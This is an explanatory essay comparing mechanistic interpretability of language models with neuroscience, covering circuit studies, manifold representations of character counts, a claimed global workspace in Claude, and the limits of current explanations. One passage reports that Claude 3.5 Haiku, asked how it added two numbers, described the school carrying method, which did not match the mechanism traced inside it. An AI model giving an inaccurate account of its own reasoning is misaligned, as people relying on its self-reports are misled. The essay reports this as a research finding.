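Kevin Wang and colleagues' (2023) study of the small language model GPT-2 is the standard example of assembling the roles of a network's parts into an algorithm. The model should complete a sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and John then hands a drink to someone with the name "Mary". The researchers traced this behavior to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has appeared twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a final group copies the remaining name to the output. The researchers checked how these groups depend on one another by patching activity along particular paths between heads, much as Li and colleagues compared perturbations to learn how the two halves of the mouse's premotor cortex are linked.

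Later studies found that a larger GPT-2 uses the same circuit for the task, but that Pythia, another family of language models, uses a different one. Within the Pythia family, the algorithm stayed much the same during training and across model sizes, although the heads that carried it out changed. An account of the algorithm's steps therefore covers the family, but a list of the heads would describe only one model at one point in training.

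In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) tried to detect whether two models use different algorithms without first describing either algorithm. They altered parts of a model that don't affect the task to produce variants that should follow the same algorithm. They then tested whether the model's activity resembles that of its own variants more than that of the other model. If it doesn't, the two models score close to 1 for similarity.

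The researchers tested the method on networks whose algorithms they had written themselves. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list, and two counted to find duplicates. Pairs of different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of one sorting and one counting algorithm scored 0.01. On the task with John and Mary, pairs of models from the same family averaged 0.73 in one family and 0.92 in the other, while pairs from different families averaged 0.13.

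This check is useful, but it requires knowing which parts of a model matter for the task. It also can't identify the algorithm. Sun and Toneva cite work by Méloux and colleagues (2025) showing that a circuit can fit several algorithms and that several circuits can fit the same algorithm, so even finding a circuit that reproduces a behaviour may not be enough to determine the algorithm.

### Counting characters along a curve

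Neuroscience has also supplied useful concepts. A language model that continues text with lines of fixed width has to predict where each line will end. It receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to add up the tokens' lengths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, does this.

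Researchers averaged a language model's activity at each character count and found that the counts lay along a curve in about six dimensions, a manifold like those neuroscientists have found in the brain. A sparse autoencoder divided the curve into features that each responded to a range of counts, and the researchers compared these features to place cells.

The curve also helped to explain the next step. Attention heads rotate it and compare it with a similar curve for the width of the line. In a simplified version, a count *c* is a point on a circle at an angle of 2*c* degrees, and a width *w* is at 2*w*. A head that rotates the count by 2*d* degrees and then compares the two points gets

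cos(2(*w* − *c* − *d*))

Each head's result is highest when exactly *d* characters remain on the line. If *d* is 10 and the line is 60 characters wide, the result is 1 at a count of 50. It is still 0.94 at a count of 40, so one head gives only a rough estimate of the remaining space. The model combines several heads with different rotations, then compares the remaining space with the length of the next word.

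When the researchers changed the activity in the subspace that represents the count, the predicted line breaks changed as expected. They also found character sequences that disrupted the counting, much like visual illusions. These results support an account that specifies both the quantities and the steps of the computation.

The comparison with place cells is weaker because it rests on similarly shaped tuning curves, which many systems that represent a position could have. The researchers also chose a task that depends on one number and knew what that number was, as did the people studying the fly's compass. Finding a curve for an unknown variable would be much harder.

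### A "global workspace" in Claude

A second, more contentious borrowed idea is global workspace theory. It holds that the brain has many specialised processes working in parallel, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared store that all of them can read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) claims that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has something with several of the same functions as this store. The paper takes no position on whether the model has experiences.

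They looked for activity that the model is ready to put into words. For each layer, they measured how a tiny change in the activity *h* for one token alters the final activity for that token and later ones. They then averaged over a thousand prompts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(layer)

*J* and the model's normal output step together give every token in the vocabulary a direction in that layer. Activity in that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output the token now or later. The researchers call activity that combines a few of these directions the J-space.

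While the model processed a Spanish passage, researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the passage as French and gave "Bonjour" as its word for hello, but continued the passage in Spanish. According to Anthropic, a model prevented from using its J-space still conversed normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions".

Anthropic also published three invited commentaries in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, called the finding a landmark. They had also suggested a test from psychology that led to one of the best experiments. Claude read a passage that implied France without naming it, and was told either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the direction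 for "France" from later layers made Claude less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it from earlier layers barely affected Claude's ability to name the country, but made it fail to avoid the word about five times as often. The same representation thus seems to have different roles in different layers, which a single ablation would not have shown.

The other commentators were more cautious about the workspace. Patrick Butlin and three colleagues accepted that some representations are especially available for reasoning and report, but were not convinced that these form one unified store. They pointed out that the method selects directions for their influence on later output, which makes the wide effects of those directions less surprising. Dehaene and Naccache noted that the brain's workspace relies on loops that sustain activity, whereas a transformer processes each token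 in a single pass through its layers.

Neel Nanda, who leads a language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings in another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He was convinced that models store intermediate results in a shared form, but gave no strong opinion on whether this resembles a global workspace. He stressed that the method finds variables but reveals little about how the model computes them. Global workspace theory has been useful here mainly as a source of experiments. Their results support the view that Claude and the brain share some functions, but are much weaker evidence that the two are organised in the same way.

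### What full access changes

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that artificial networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because researchers can't see inside them. Researchers can record every connection strength and every unit's activity before, during and after training. They can rerun a network from exactly the same state, or copy it and edit only one copy. Barrett and colleagues add that researchers can know every example the network learned from. Neuroscientists have none of this for any animal. For many commercial models, however, only the company's staff have such access.

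Artificial networks also lack some properties that may make brains easier to read. Whittington and Dorrell argue that limited energy and non-negative firing rates push a brain towards representing separate variables in separate neurons. The lists of numbers in a transformer can include negative values without penalty, so there is no similar pressure against mixing variables. Every fly also has the same cell types in the same places, whereas two networks trained from different starting values can use different units for the same job. A wiring diagram of the fly stays useful for decades, but companies replace their models every year or so.

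Language models resemble the microprocessor in that the same parts serve many unrelated tasks. People who study these models can therefore rely less on the defence that brain circuits are more specialised than a chip.

### How much of a model researchers can explain

The most complete explanations of artificial networks are of tiny ones. Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers and finds the remainder after division by 113. It converts each number to angles on several circles, combines the angles using trigonometry, and gives the highest score to the answer whose angles match. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that networks with a slightly different design learned another algorithm for the same task.

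Researchers have explained particular behaviours in large models. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the total, and another computed its last digit. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of carrying the one. But the researchers traced a simplified replacement for the model, and reported that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

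No one has given an algorithmic account of a whole language model. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka observe that most studies address only parts of that goal, and Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, conclude that current methods are still far from explaining everything these models do. According to Sun and Toneva, the work is difficult to extend because it is hard to write down a candidate algorithm for predicting text in general, and because a search for the responsible circuit may return the entire model.

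### Is neuroscience a fair guide?

Pessimists see neuroscience's slow progress as a warning. Barrett and colleagues argued in 2019 that better experimental tools are necessary but not sufficient, because networks are hard to understand even when their units are simple and researchers have full access to them. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) argues that interpretability researchers have concentrated too much on which parts do what and too little on defining the behaviour they want to explain, much the same complaint that Krakauer and colleagues made about neuroscience. To study deception in a model, for instance, researchers would first have to decide what counts as lying for such a system.

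Optimists think the comparison underrates what access makes possible. Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, argued in a 2021 note that this access makes artificial networks far easier to study than brains. Simon and colleagues expect a scientific theory of how networks learn, partly because experiments are so easy to repeat. They compare this theory to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. The theory would mainly describe training and broad statistics, so its success would not by itself reveal the steps behind a particular answer. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) expect methods to pass in both directions between neuroscience and the study of artificial networks.

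The warning seems right about inference, since complete recordings of artificial networks did not stop researchers from overrating selective units or reading too much into probes. It is less convincing about how fast the field will move. Neuroscientists argued for years over whether the firing rates of neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) ramp or step, largely because they could not record enough of the neurons at once. That kind of dispute need not arise in an artificial network, where researchers can record every unit. Problems with a method can also be found quickly. Sparse autoencoders became popular around 2023, and within about two years other researchers had shown that many of the features they found changed when the training was repeated.
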